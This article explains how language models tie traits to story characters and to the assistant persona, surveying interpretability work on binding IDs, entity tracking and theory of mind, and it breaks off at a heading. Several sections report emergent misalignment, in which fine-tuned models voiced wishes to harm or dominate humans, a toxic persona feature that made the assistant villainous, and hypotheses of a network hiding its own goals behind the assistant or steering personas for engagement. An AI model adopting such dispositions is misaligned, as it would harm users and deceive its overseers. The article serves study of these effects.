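# How language models attach traits to characters and to the assistant

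## The assistant, the characters it writes, and the question of binding

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and present users with one fairly steady character, polite and eager to help, which developers usually call the assistant. The same model will write a murderer's confession or a frightened child's diary on request, and to do it well, it has to produce cruel or frightened sentences. Many people now take advice from these assistants, so it matters whether a trait the model has written into a character can turn up in the assistant.

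### From predicting text to answering as the assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces what researchers call a base model. Developers feed a network an enormous amount of text, such as books, news, code and forum threads, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts each next token well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of what good prediction requires. A base model completed a passage in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the completed passage, he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a passage like that plausibly, the network needs some working model of what David wants and what Linda does not know. By training on many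 such passages, it learns to simulate a great many characters, and nothing in pretraining singles out one of them as the model's own voice.

The second stage, post-training, does that. It relies on a chat format, which lays out a conversation as a single document, like a script, with markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The model continues the document from the start of the assistant's turn, and the product displays the continuation as a reply. Even a base model can do this roughly. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model replied in a similar way. During post-training, developers adjust the weights on many such dialogues to make accurate and helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Many products also place a system prompt,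 which contains standing instructions, before the first user turn.

The same network weights process everything in the document, including the user's complaints, the assistant's earlier replies and any story inside them.

### Depicting and enacting

Suppose a user asks for a scene in which an innkeeper takes a traveller's last coin on a winter night, sends her to sleep in the stable and enjoys doing it. The model writes the scene, including the innkeeper's cruelty. The user then says that her sister has asked to stay for a month, and asks the assistant how to say no.

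In the first reply the model *depicts* cruelty, because it represents the trait as the innkeeper's. If the second reply recommended humiliating the sister, the assistant would *enact* cruelty, because the trait would show in its own behaviour. The same insult could appear in either reply, so the distinction depends on whose conduct the insult is, not on its wording. A trait here can be any lasting disposition, preference, emotional tendency or conditional habit, so the same distinction applies to an innkeeper who is anxious, loves spreadsheets, or lies only to strangers.

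Role-play falls between the assistant and the story character. If a user tells the model to be an innkeeper, the innkeeper speaks in the first person, in the turn where the assistant normally speaks. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the assistant, the role-play persona and the story character as separate settings. It creates a role-play persona with a system prompt of the form "You are X", where X might be an English teacher or a dog called Poppy. A story character appears inside a narrative that another voice tells.

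### The persona selection model

The most developed account of how the assistant relates to the rest of the cast is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. They claim no originality for the underlying idea, which other writers had discussed since 2022. On their account, pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over personas, and this includes many hypotheses about what the assistant in a transcript might be like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each post-training example then counts as evidence. If the example pairs an input x with a reply y, the hypotheses on which the assistant would answer x with y gain weight and the others lose it, much as in Bayes' rule:

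P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

The outcome is still a distribution, but a narrower one, and the current conversation will shift it again. To predict what a chat product will do, they recommend asking what the assistant character would do.

This makes sense of a result that surprised many people in 2025. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, training it a little further on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code. The model then expressed wishes to harm or dominate humans in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so on the persona selection model the training gives more weight to malicious assistants. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers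 no longer have the broad effect, because a helpful assistant would write them too. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Most of their evidence predates their post, however, so the account has so far explained more results than it has predicted.

The paper also doubts that this account is complete, and asks whether all of a chat product's goal-directed behaviour originates in the assistant character or whether the network could have goals of its own. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", a network that pursues its own alien goals and uses the assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the simulation and has no goals of its own, just as the laws of physics have none. Between these is the "router", a simple mechanism that post-training might add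 to switch among personas, for example to keep users engaged, even though no persona has that goal.

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user* turn in which the user flips a coin to choose a task. Heads meant a probability puzzle about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model typically stayed near even odds over many variants of the test. The assistant's preferences had thus affected text outside its own turn. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, among them that the network itself has taken on the assistant's preferences, and that post-training strengthens the assistant's traits in everything the model generates, which they call persona leakage. The result makes it harder to assume that traits stay fully separate between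 characters, though it is not evidence that a character like the innkeeper can pass traits to the assistant.

They also leave open whether the account will continue to hold. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and longer post-training gives a network more opportunity to learn behaviour that no pretrained character had. Their impression, for which they offer no measurement, is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide over that year.

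### Looking inside the network

Researchers use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, to learn how a model keeps track of its characters, because its behaviour alone does not show this.

As a model processes text, each layer computes lists of numbers at every token. These are its activations. One can picture such a list as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions, and many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to particular directions in that space. The *residual stream* is the running list at each token, to which every layer adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form that amounts to this:

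next state = current state + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. *Attention* moves information between tokens. It scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then copies information across in proportion to the scores. Attention is how a word in the advice about the sister could draw on the innkeeper's dialogue further up the page.

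A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a single direction, that researchers fit to labelled activations to detect a property such as "the speaker is being cruel". A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Researchers test for causes by intervening. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs and observe how the output changes. A negative multiple pushes the output the opposite way.

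*Activation patching* replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another. A researcher could run the model on the inn scene and on a version in which the traveller is the cruel one, copy the activations at a few chosen tokens from the second run into the first, and check whether the model changes its answer about who was cruel. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) recommends the method for testing whether a specific internal activation contributes to a difference in behaviour.

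Individual neurons make poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* gets around this by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding the model's activations from only a few of them at a time. Each direction is a *feature*, and many features match something a person can name, such as sarcasm. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so the name is a guess until an intervention supports it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a feature scientifically useful only when its interpretation is paired with a causal test.

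### The same directions in characters and in the assistant

Published evidence suggests that a model uses shared directions for the cruelty of characters and the conduct of the assistant, which makes binding important.

The clearest case comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in domains such as health and car maintenance, and it became broadly malicious. They then compared its activations before and after the training, using a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They steered with each of the thousand features whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions, and found ten that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable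 characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the assistant answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

Steering a model along a direction that marks villains in other people's prose can therefore cause the assistant to act villainous. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports this with a similar feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Steering alone raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with a maximum of 35% after fine-tuning. But in the OpenAI experiment, the feature rose because the training data put bad advice in the assistant's own turns. The experiment did not test the assistant after having the model write a villain, so it leaves open whether depicting a villain changes the assistant at all.

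The overlap extends beyond villainy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories about characters and showed that the same vectors shift the assistant's stated preferences. Marks and colleagues list further cases, such as a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active both when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about characters who face one. They caution that features carried over from pretraining may simply be easier for researchers to interpret, in which case the known examples would overstate how much the assistant shares with other characters.

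Sharing a direction with villains also does not make the assistant identical to one. If fine-tuning on insecure code simply replaced the assistant with a villain the model could already play, an ordinary model playing that villain should resemble the fine-tuned one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire on moral values while playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. None of the eight reproduced the moral profile of the models fine-tuned on insecure code. This is evidence against a simple replacement, though eight characters are a small sample of the villains a model could play, and a questionnaire is a weak measure of behavior.

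### The binding hypothesis

If a model uses the same directions to represent traits in characters and in the assistant, it needs a further record, called *binding*, of who has the trait. The hope that binding keeps a depicted trait from becoming the assistant's own can be divided into three claims, which need different experiments to test.

1. Within a context, the model ties each trait to the character who has it.
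2. When the model speaks as the assistant, it uses only the traits it has tied to the assistant.
3. Training on text about a character changes the model's picture of that character and leaves the assistant alone.

The first is about whether the model tracks which trait belongs to which character. After the inn scene, it should attribute the cruelty to the innkeeper and the exhaustion to the traveller, even if the names or the order of the sentences change. Correct answers aren't enough to show this, because the model could be guessing that innkeepers in such stories tend to be cruel. Patching can show whether a tag links each character to its trait. Research on binding IDs, which are vectors that an entity and its attribute share, looks for such tags.

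Claim 2 is about use, but it covers only the dispositions that shape the assistant's own conduct. The assistant should still use what it knows about others. To advise on the sister, it has to take the user's reluctance into account, and if the user asks what the innkeeper would have said, it should be able to answer. A direct test would put the question about the sister to the model after the cruel scene, after an equally long scene with a kind innkeeper, and after no scene, and compare the advice. A model could pass the first test by naming the innkeeper as the cruel party and still fail this one by giving colder advice than it otherwise would, because a direction that the scene activated continues to influence later tokens.

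The third claim concerns weights rather than activations. The activations that record who was cruel at the inn belong to one conversation and don't affect the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which the model uses to write every character. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on thousands of scenes with the cruel innkeeper. Training favours any change in the weights that makes those scenes more probable, and more than one change would. The model could learn that this innkeeper is cruel, but it could equally learn that innkeepers are cruel or that whoever is speaking is cruel. Each of these would improve its predictions on the training text. Even perfect binding within every scene would not determine which of them the weights encode.

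The persona selection model does not settle in advance whether a character's traits will carry over to the assistant either. Under a strict reading, a scene about an innkeeper is evidence only about the innkeeper. But Marks and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Tice and colleagues, who increased the share of pretraining text that describes AI systems behaving badly and got a worse-behaved assistant. Those texts were about AIs, and the assistant is an AI, so a character's similarity to the assistant may matter. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examines the harder case, in which the assistant acquires traits from human characters. Testing claim 3 with the innkeeper would mean finishing the fine-tuning, opening a new conversation that does not mention an inn, and asking the assistant how to tell a sister that she cannot stay.

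## How a model ties an attribute to the right entity in its context

The claim that a model ties each trait to the right character within a text is easier to test than the claims about conduct and training. A researcher can write the text, ask the model who has which attribute, and alter its activations before it answers to see what the answer depends on. Most of this work uses simpler attributes than cruelty, such as the country where someone lives or the object in a box, because a program can check the answer.

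### Binding IDs

The idea of a binding ID comes from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). In the main task, the model reads a short passage saying that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and is then asked which city Bob lives in. The model's weights store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which it learned in pretraining. But the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in this passage, so the activations have to carry it.

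Feng and Steinhardt call the people entities and the countries attributes. They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, the binding ID. The activations at "Alice" encode the name and tag 0, and those at "France" encode the country and tag 0. Bob and Thailand both get tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute that has Bob's tag. The tag does not depend on who Bob is, so if the second sentence had placed Carol in Peru, Carol and Peru would have had tag 1.

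Feng and Steinhardt tested the proposal on LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with 30 billion weights, by patching activations between passages. Suppose another passage begins with Carol in Peru. If the activations at "France" hold only a country and a tag, replacing them with the activations at "Peru" should make the model place Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok. They call this property *factorizability*, and the model behaved as they predicted. When they replaced the activations at both the first name and the first country, the model answered correctly about the new name, and when they asked about the old one, it spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers. They kept the activations at the later names and countries fixed during these swaps, so the change could affect the answer only through the replaced tokens.

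The tags should also work wherever they stand in the text, a property Feng and Steinhardt call *position independence*. The models in the study apply position information inside each attention step instead of writing it into the residual stream. This let the researchers make attention treat the activations at "Alice" as if they stood where "Bob" was, and the reverse, without changing the activations. If the model paired names with countries by location, its answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. The model did favour whichever country seemed to stand later, whoever the question was about, so the researchers treat this preference as a bias separate from binding. Their accuracy measure corrects for it by subtracting each country's median score before comparing the countries.

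### Adding and swapping the tags

Neither result shows what a tag is made of. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that the model simply adds it. Write e for an entity, a for an attribute and k for the number of the pair. The activations are then

entity: Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute: Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f is a vector for the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand", and b is a vector for the tag. Nobody can observe b on its own, but the difference between two tags is enough for an experiment. The researchers took the activations at the second country in many passages, subtracted the activations at the first country in others, and averaged over 500 samples. The particular countries cancel out and leave roughly Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0). They found the difference for names in the same way.

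If the formula is right, adding Δ_A(1) to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap the countries' tags without changing the countries. Feng and Steinhardt call this a mean intervention. Without it, LLaMA-30B correctly answered 99% of questions about the first person and 100% of those about the second. After they swapped the countries' tags, accuracy fell to 0% and 3%. Swapping the names' tags instead gave 0% and 1%. When they swapped both, each name again shared a tag with its own country, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length, and accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%.

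An invented example with three-number vectors, using the text "Mara is cruel, Tom is kind", shows why two swaps cancel. The first number identifies the person, the second identifies the trait, and the third is the tag, which is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

| Token | Content | Tag | Activation | After swapping the traits' tags | After swapping all tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
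| cruel | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Tom | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| kind | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, −1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

To answer "What is Mara like?", this toy model multiplies Mara's third number by the third number of each trait and picks the trait with the larger product. At first "cruel" scores 1 × 1 = 1 and "kind" scores 1 × −1 = −1, so the answer is "cruel". The difference between the tags is (0, 0, −2). Adding it to "cruel" and subtracting it from "kind" gives the fifth column, where "cruel" scores −1 and "kind" scores 1, so Mara is now kind and Tom is cruel. The second numbers haven't changed, so the model represents cruelty and kindness as before, and only their owners have switched. In the last column Mara's own tag has flipped too, so "cruel" scores −1 × −1 = 1 and the answer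 is "cruel" again.

A random vector would not change these answers if it barely changed the third number. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the tags. The toy is also simpler because it uses the same tag for a name and its trait. The formula allows b_E and b_A to differ, and if they do, the model must have learned which name tag goes with which attribute tag.

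### How far the tags reach

The tags seem to form a continuous space. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt took a passage with two pairs and replaced the original tags with mixtures of known ones. Most mixtures worked, including some well outside the range of the originals, as long as the two tags were far enough apart. When they were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs.

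The tags also carry over from one kind of text to another. In the capitals task, which uses passages with three people and three countries, the researchers replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from sentences about which fruit people like and 71% with tags from sentences about coloured shapes. It was 88% with tags from the capitals task itself and 31%, close to chance, with random tags. The same interventions worked on most of their tasks in the larger LLaMA and Pythia models, and worked better as model size increased.

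Tags affect the conclusions a model draws in several steps as well as the facts it repeats. In one variant, the passage places Elizabeth in the capital of France, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan and then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65B answered 73% of such questions about the first person correctly. Swapping one side's tags reduced this to about 25%, and swapping both sides' tags brought it back to 71%. In a story, a wrong tag on "cruel" could therefore affect the model's predictions about what a character does next.

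A multiple-choice task gave a different result. The prompt listed two labelled options, for example C for "Negative" and A for "Positive", then a film review, and the model had to answer with a letter. LLaMA-30B could not do this, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They copied activations from a prompt with the letters swapped, but only at the end of each option, the "ative" of "Negative" and the space after it. The text there and the order of the options are the same in both prompts. On the binding ID account, the activations there should hold only the option's text and its tag, so copying them should not affect the answer. Instead, it reversed the model's answers almost completely. The activations at the end of the option must already contain the letter itself, with no tag in between, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*. A test for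 tags alone could therefore miss some of a model's bindings.

### Order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt leave open what the tags for the first pair in different passages have in common, beyond being first. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) concludes that being first is most of what they share. It defines an *ordering ID* as the position of an entity or attribute in the order of mention, whether or not the text connects it to anything.

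In one experiment, each text put seven objects in seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with a sentence about one box for the model to complete. The researchers collected the activations at the box's name in that last sentence across 1,000 texts. They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly around layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned.

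Moving the activations along this direction changed the model's answer. For Box Z, which should contain the coffee, one step made the model answer "stone" and two steps "map". Some steps repeated an answer or skipped one, because each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, and a step of fixed size can fall short of the next range or overshoot it. Dai and colleagues found a similar direction in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama model fine-tuned on code. To check that the direction did not just encode token position, they added filler such as "I will find out that" to the front of the text. This moved every box to a later token but kept the boxes in the same order, and the value along the direction had almost no correlation with the filler's length.

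In another test, they rewrote the texts so that nothing was in any box. The coffee and Box Z, for example, were "scattered around". The order codes of each object and the box mentioned with it still correlated almost as strongly as before. The direction therefore mainly records the order in which things are mentioned, and very little about whether one belongs to the other. In the original texts, the objects and their boxes come in the same order, so matching them by order gives the right answer. But a novelist might introduce an innkeeper and a traveller and then write that the second was exhausted and the first was cruel. A model that matched traits to people by order alone would wrongly make the traveller cruel.

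A character usually has more than one attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied this case in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. In their texts, Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, and Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm. They trained a regression on the activations at each city to predict two numbers, one for the person the city belongs to, in order of introduction, and one for the relation, such as birthplace or home. Two to five directions in the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct were enough for a near-perfect fit. The cities form a rough grid when plotted along the best two directions, with people on one axis and relations on the other.

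To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues gave it a question that shows an example instead of naming the relation: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to work out that Perm is where Sean lives now, then find where Jose lives now. Moving a city's activations across the grid changed the model's score for that city, which was highest in the cell for the person and relation in the question. Larger disturbances along the grid directions reduced accuracy sharply, while the same disturbances along random directions had little or no effect. They also found the grid in Qwen3-8B, and in texts where the people do not all have the same set of relations. All of their main texts are synthetic, although they used a language model to vary the prose.

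### Three ways of finding the answer

Order works well as a guide when there are two or three people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested what happens with up to twenty, using nine chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the models retrieve a bound entity in three ways.

They separated these by patching between two texts. In the original, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the second text and copied the residual stream at its last token into the run on the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. What the model then says about the first text depends on what it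 copied:

- A *positional* reference means "the second pair", because Ann is in the second pair of the other text. In the original, the second pair leads to jam.
- A *lexical* reference means "whatever goes with Ann", which in the original is ale.
- A *reflexive* reference is a pointer to the answer's own token, so it leads to pie.

Without a swap the model would answer "tea", so each result identifies one kind of reference.

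The reflexive reference exists because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so the activations at "Tim" cannot hold anything about tea, and the model cannot later find the name by searching for tea there. The "tea" token instead picks up a pointer to "Tim". When asked who loves tea, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to the name.

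Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the copied activations contained the word "pie" rather than a pointer. They changed the other text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text never mentions. If the activations had carried the answer itself, the model would have answered "cod" after the swap, but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they copied activations from one layer later, after retrieval, so it was able to name a food absent from the original text.

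How much the model relies on each kind of reference depends on where the pair appears in the context. With twenty groups of entities in Gemma 2 2B, the positional reference almost fully determined the answer for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the answers that matched none of the three references came from groups near the one the positional reference indicated, seemingly because the model could locate the right group only roughly. In the middle, the model relied more on lexical and reflexive references. It used the reflexive reference when the question asked for the first item in a group, such as the name, mostly the lexical reference when it asked for the last item, and both when it asked for a middle item.

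To check that the account was complete, the researchers wrote a formula for the score that the model gives to the entity in group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) if i = i_L + w_ref(i_R) if i = i_R

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive references point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P, so that it can be broad in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. With weights fitted to thousands of patched runs, the full formula scored 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well its predictions matched Gemma's output. A version that put all the probability on i_P scored 0.44, worse than spreading the probability evenly over all the groups, which scored 0.50. Leaving out the reflexive term cut the score from 0.95 to 0.69 when the question asked for the first item, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 when it asked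 for the last.

In ordinary text, Ann's position (the positional reference), her name (the lexical one) and the pointer to her food (the reflexive one) all lead to the same pair, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to construct texts in which these references conflicted. When the positional reference agreed with either of the other two, the model consistently answered with the entity that both pointed to.

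### Crowded texts

The positional reference weakens as the number of groups rises from three to twenty. More groups also make the text longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with empty sentences until all had the same length. The pattern stayed nearly the same, which means the number of entities matters more than the number of words. But when filler brought the text to 10,000 tokens, the positional information for the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group, and the lexical reference weakened too. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

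Part of the difficulty seems to arise when the model first records the groups. Simple classifiers trained on activations at the entity tokens could tell the first and last groups apart but confused the middle ones, more so as the list grew. This fits the finding that LLaMA-13B cannot distinguish two tags that are too close together.

How often a model answers correctly would not be enough to locate the difficulty. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) makes the point with a small model of recall. Let s be the probability that the network has kept a binding, a the probability that it can find a binding it has kept, and b the probability of guessing right. Then

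recall = b + (1 − b) × s × a

With b = 0.1, recall is 0.55 whether the network keeps half of its bindings and always finds them or keeps all of them and finds half. Only a measurement inside the network can distinguish the two cases. For characters, the difference is between a model that never recorded that the innkeeper was cruel and one that recorded it but failed to look it up when asked.

Binding errors also remain after other errors have gone. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) tested models on turning written resource-allocation problems into equations. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, nearly always failed because it could not write suitable equations. At 32 billion parameters, 86% of failures had the right equations with the wrong numbers. Accuracy also dropped sharply as the problems grew. This is a looser sense of binding, since the experiment did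 not look for tags, and a model can put a number in the wrong place for other reasons. But the results suggest that a larger model may get the general structure of a situation right and still mix up which detail goes where.

### When the facts change

People in stories change, and in 2023 Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced a simple test of whether models can track similar changes. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes someone adding, removing or moving objects, and the model must say what a box contains at the end. According to Dai and colleagues' summary of the results, models can learn to do this, but those pretrained only on text do not do it consistently, and performance declines as the situations become more complex.

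In 2024 Prakash and colleagues traced how a model answers when nothing changes and it only has to recall the list. The circuit they found has four groups of attention heads, the units within each layer that score and copy information. If the question is what Box 1 contains, one group gathers the object's position in the list at the earlier mention of Box 1. The next group copies that position to the mention of Box 1 in the question, and another passes it to the last token. The final group uses it to attend to the object and raises the probability of that word. Researchers call this kind of step a lookback, because a later token uses a copied reference to fetch information from an earlier one.

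*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model updates its record of what each box contains after every sentence. If it did, its activations at the end of the text should show where each object is. Probes trained to read these locations from CodeLlama-13B were less than 30% accurate on objects the text had mentioned, against about 12% by chance. Probes trained to detect only whether an object was in the box named in the question were nearly 90% accurate, against 50% by chance. Further probes found no sign that the model works through the changes in order from layer to layer. It seems to combine all the relevant sentences at once, only after it reaches the question.

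The model handles a new object put in a box much as it handles the original list. The heads involved are partly different, but they do similar jobs and pass on the same kind of order information. When an object is taken out, the model marks it with a "remove" tag that makes it less likely to appear in the answer. The tag that matters is on the object, not on the pair of object and box. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag from the object's token, the model again answered that the object was in the box. Erasing it from the box's token made no difference, even though a probe could read it there. This shortcut never causes an error in the original test, because no object is in two boxes.

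So they wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds of text in which it should cause errors, and counted how often the model left out an object it should have named.

| What the text does | Objects wrongly dropped, CodeLlama-13B | Objects wrongly dropped, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3, then asks about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Removes a pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has a pill, then asks about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
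| Removes the peach from Box 1, puts a peach in Box 0, then asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The predictions held, especially for the smaller model. Erasing the tag at the best single layer repaired 59% to 74% of the errors in the first two kinds of text, but only 24% of CodeLlama's errors in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right. Llama made only about three errors of that kind, too few to judge the repair.

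The middle row has a counterpart among characters. In a story, a sergeant and a recruit might both be frightened, the sergeant overcomes his fear, and a reader asks how the recruit feels. If a model cancelled fear the way CodeLlama cancels a pill, it might say that the recruit is calm. Tang and colleagues did not test anything like this, and "frightened" may not work like the name of an object, but someone could check the prediction with a few hundred short stories.

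Fine-tuning seems to preserve the machinery for tracking entities. Prakash and colleagues state this conclusion in the title of their 2024 paper, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. In the same year, Dai and colleagues found the ordering direction in both the base Llama model and a version fine-tuned on code. Earlier work cited by Tang and colleagues found that training on code helps with the boxes, but CodeLlama, which was trained on code, still takes the shortcut with "remove". This evidence is about the lookup machinery, which can retrieve a kind innkeeper or a cruel one, so it doesn't indicate which traits a model will give its characters after fine-tuning.

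### Reading the bindings directly

If bindings occupy a few directions, a probe might read them without prompting the model. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt proposed *propositional probes* in 2024, which extract whole statements from the activations, such as "the CEO lives in Canada". The probes are meant to monitor the state of the world that a model has recorded from its context. This matters most where the model's answer might differ from that record, for instance because a stereotype biases the answer.

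The 2026 study of the grid includes a test of this kind. A nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada, and the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The CEO is therefore a woman, which a model that relied on stereotype would get wrong. Dai and colleagues used their grid directions to read, from the activations at "female", which of the two people the word belonged to. They were right 95% of the time in texts that fit the stereotype and 94% in texts that went against it, which they report is better than the average for the 2024 probes.

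These figures measure how well the probe reads the activations, not how often the model would have given the stereotyped answer. If the model gave that answer while the probe read the binding correctly, then in terms of the recall formula it would have kept the binding but failed to use it. Such a probe would also work only on a limited range of texts. On a collection of real documents, Dai and colleagues could identify the grid when the passages resembled the texts on which they had fitted it.

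### From boxes to traits

None of the experiments described here uses a personality trait as the attribute or the assistant as the entity. The people in them have home cities, fruits, hobbies and instruments. The closest thing to a trait is a preference, as when Carol from Italy likes arts or Bob "hates being a guard" in one of the texts for the grid.

Traits may be harder for a model to tie to the right character than countries are. A country can be named in one word, but a writer usually shows cruelty over several sentences, through what a character says and does, and may never use the word. Feng and Steinhardt came closest to testing this with short biographies from which the model had to work out each person's occupation. Swapping in the activations for a different name worked, but swapping in those for a different biography did not, because they replaced only its first token and the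 rest of the description remained. These results don't make clear where a model stores an attribute that it has to infer from a whole passage, or whether it attaches a single tag to it.

A model might also confuse relations that have similar meanings. Dai and colleagues used the texts about Bob's jobs to test whether the grid reflects meaning as well as order. They found that relations with similar meanings get similar places on it. For example, working as a coach lies close to serving as an editor, and hating to be a guard lies close to disliking being a student. "Is cruel" and "pretends to be cruel" are also close in meaning, but one describes a bully and the other an actor. If the model stores them in neighbouring cells, it could name the right person and still get the relation wrong.

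The capitals passage names Alice in the same sentence as her country, but a chat mostly identifies the assistant by its turns. Much of what the model could attribute to the assistant lies in its earlier replies, with no sentence that pairs a name with an attribute. An experiment on the assistant would therefore need a different kind of passage, in which the assistant's own turns show a trait and a character in a story shows the opposite. The researcher would swap the speaker tags, if there are any, and see which trait the model then ascribes to the assistant.

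## How a model keeps one character's beliefs apart from another's

Nothing in the capitals passage contradicts the statement that Alice lives in France. A belief is harder to bind to a character, because the character may believe something that the rest of the text shows to be false. The model then has to give one answer about what the character believes and a different one about what is true.

### The false-belief task

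Psychologists use a short story to test whether children can keep another person's beliefs apart from their own. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" is relying on their own knowledge of where the marble is. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used this test in a 1985 study, and many psychologists treat success on it as a sign of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and to others.

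A language model could give the right answer without tracking Sally's belief, because the story appears in many textbooks and web pages and the model may just repeat the familiar ending. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT models solved false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, but Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to the stories, which would not trouble a person, made performance collapse. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned only to reproduce correct answers scored competitively on the usual tests, which suggests that a model may be able to pass them without simulating anyone's mental state.

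### Bob, Carla and the lookback

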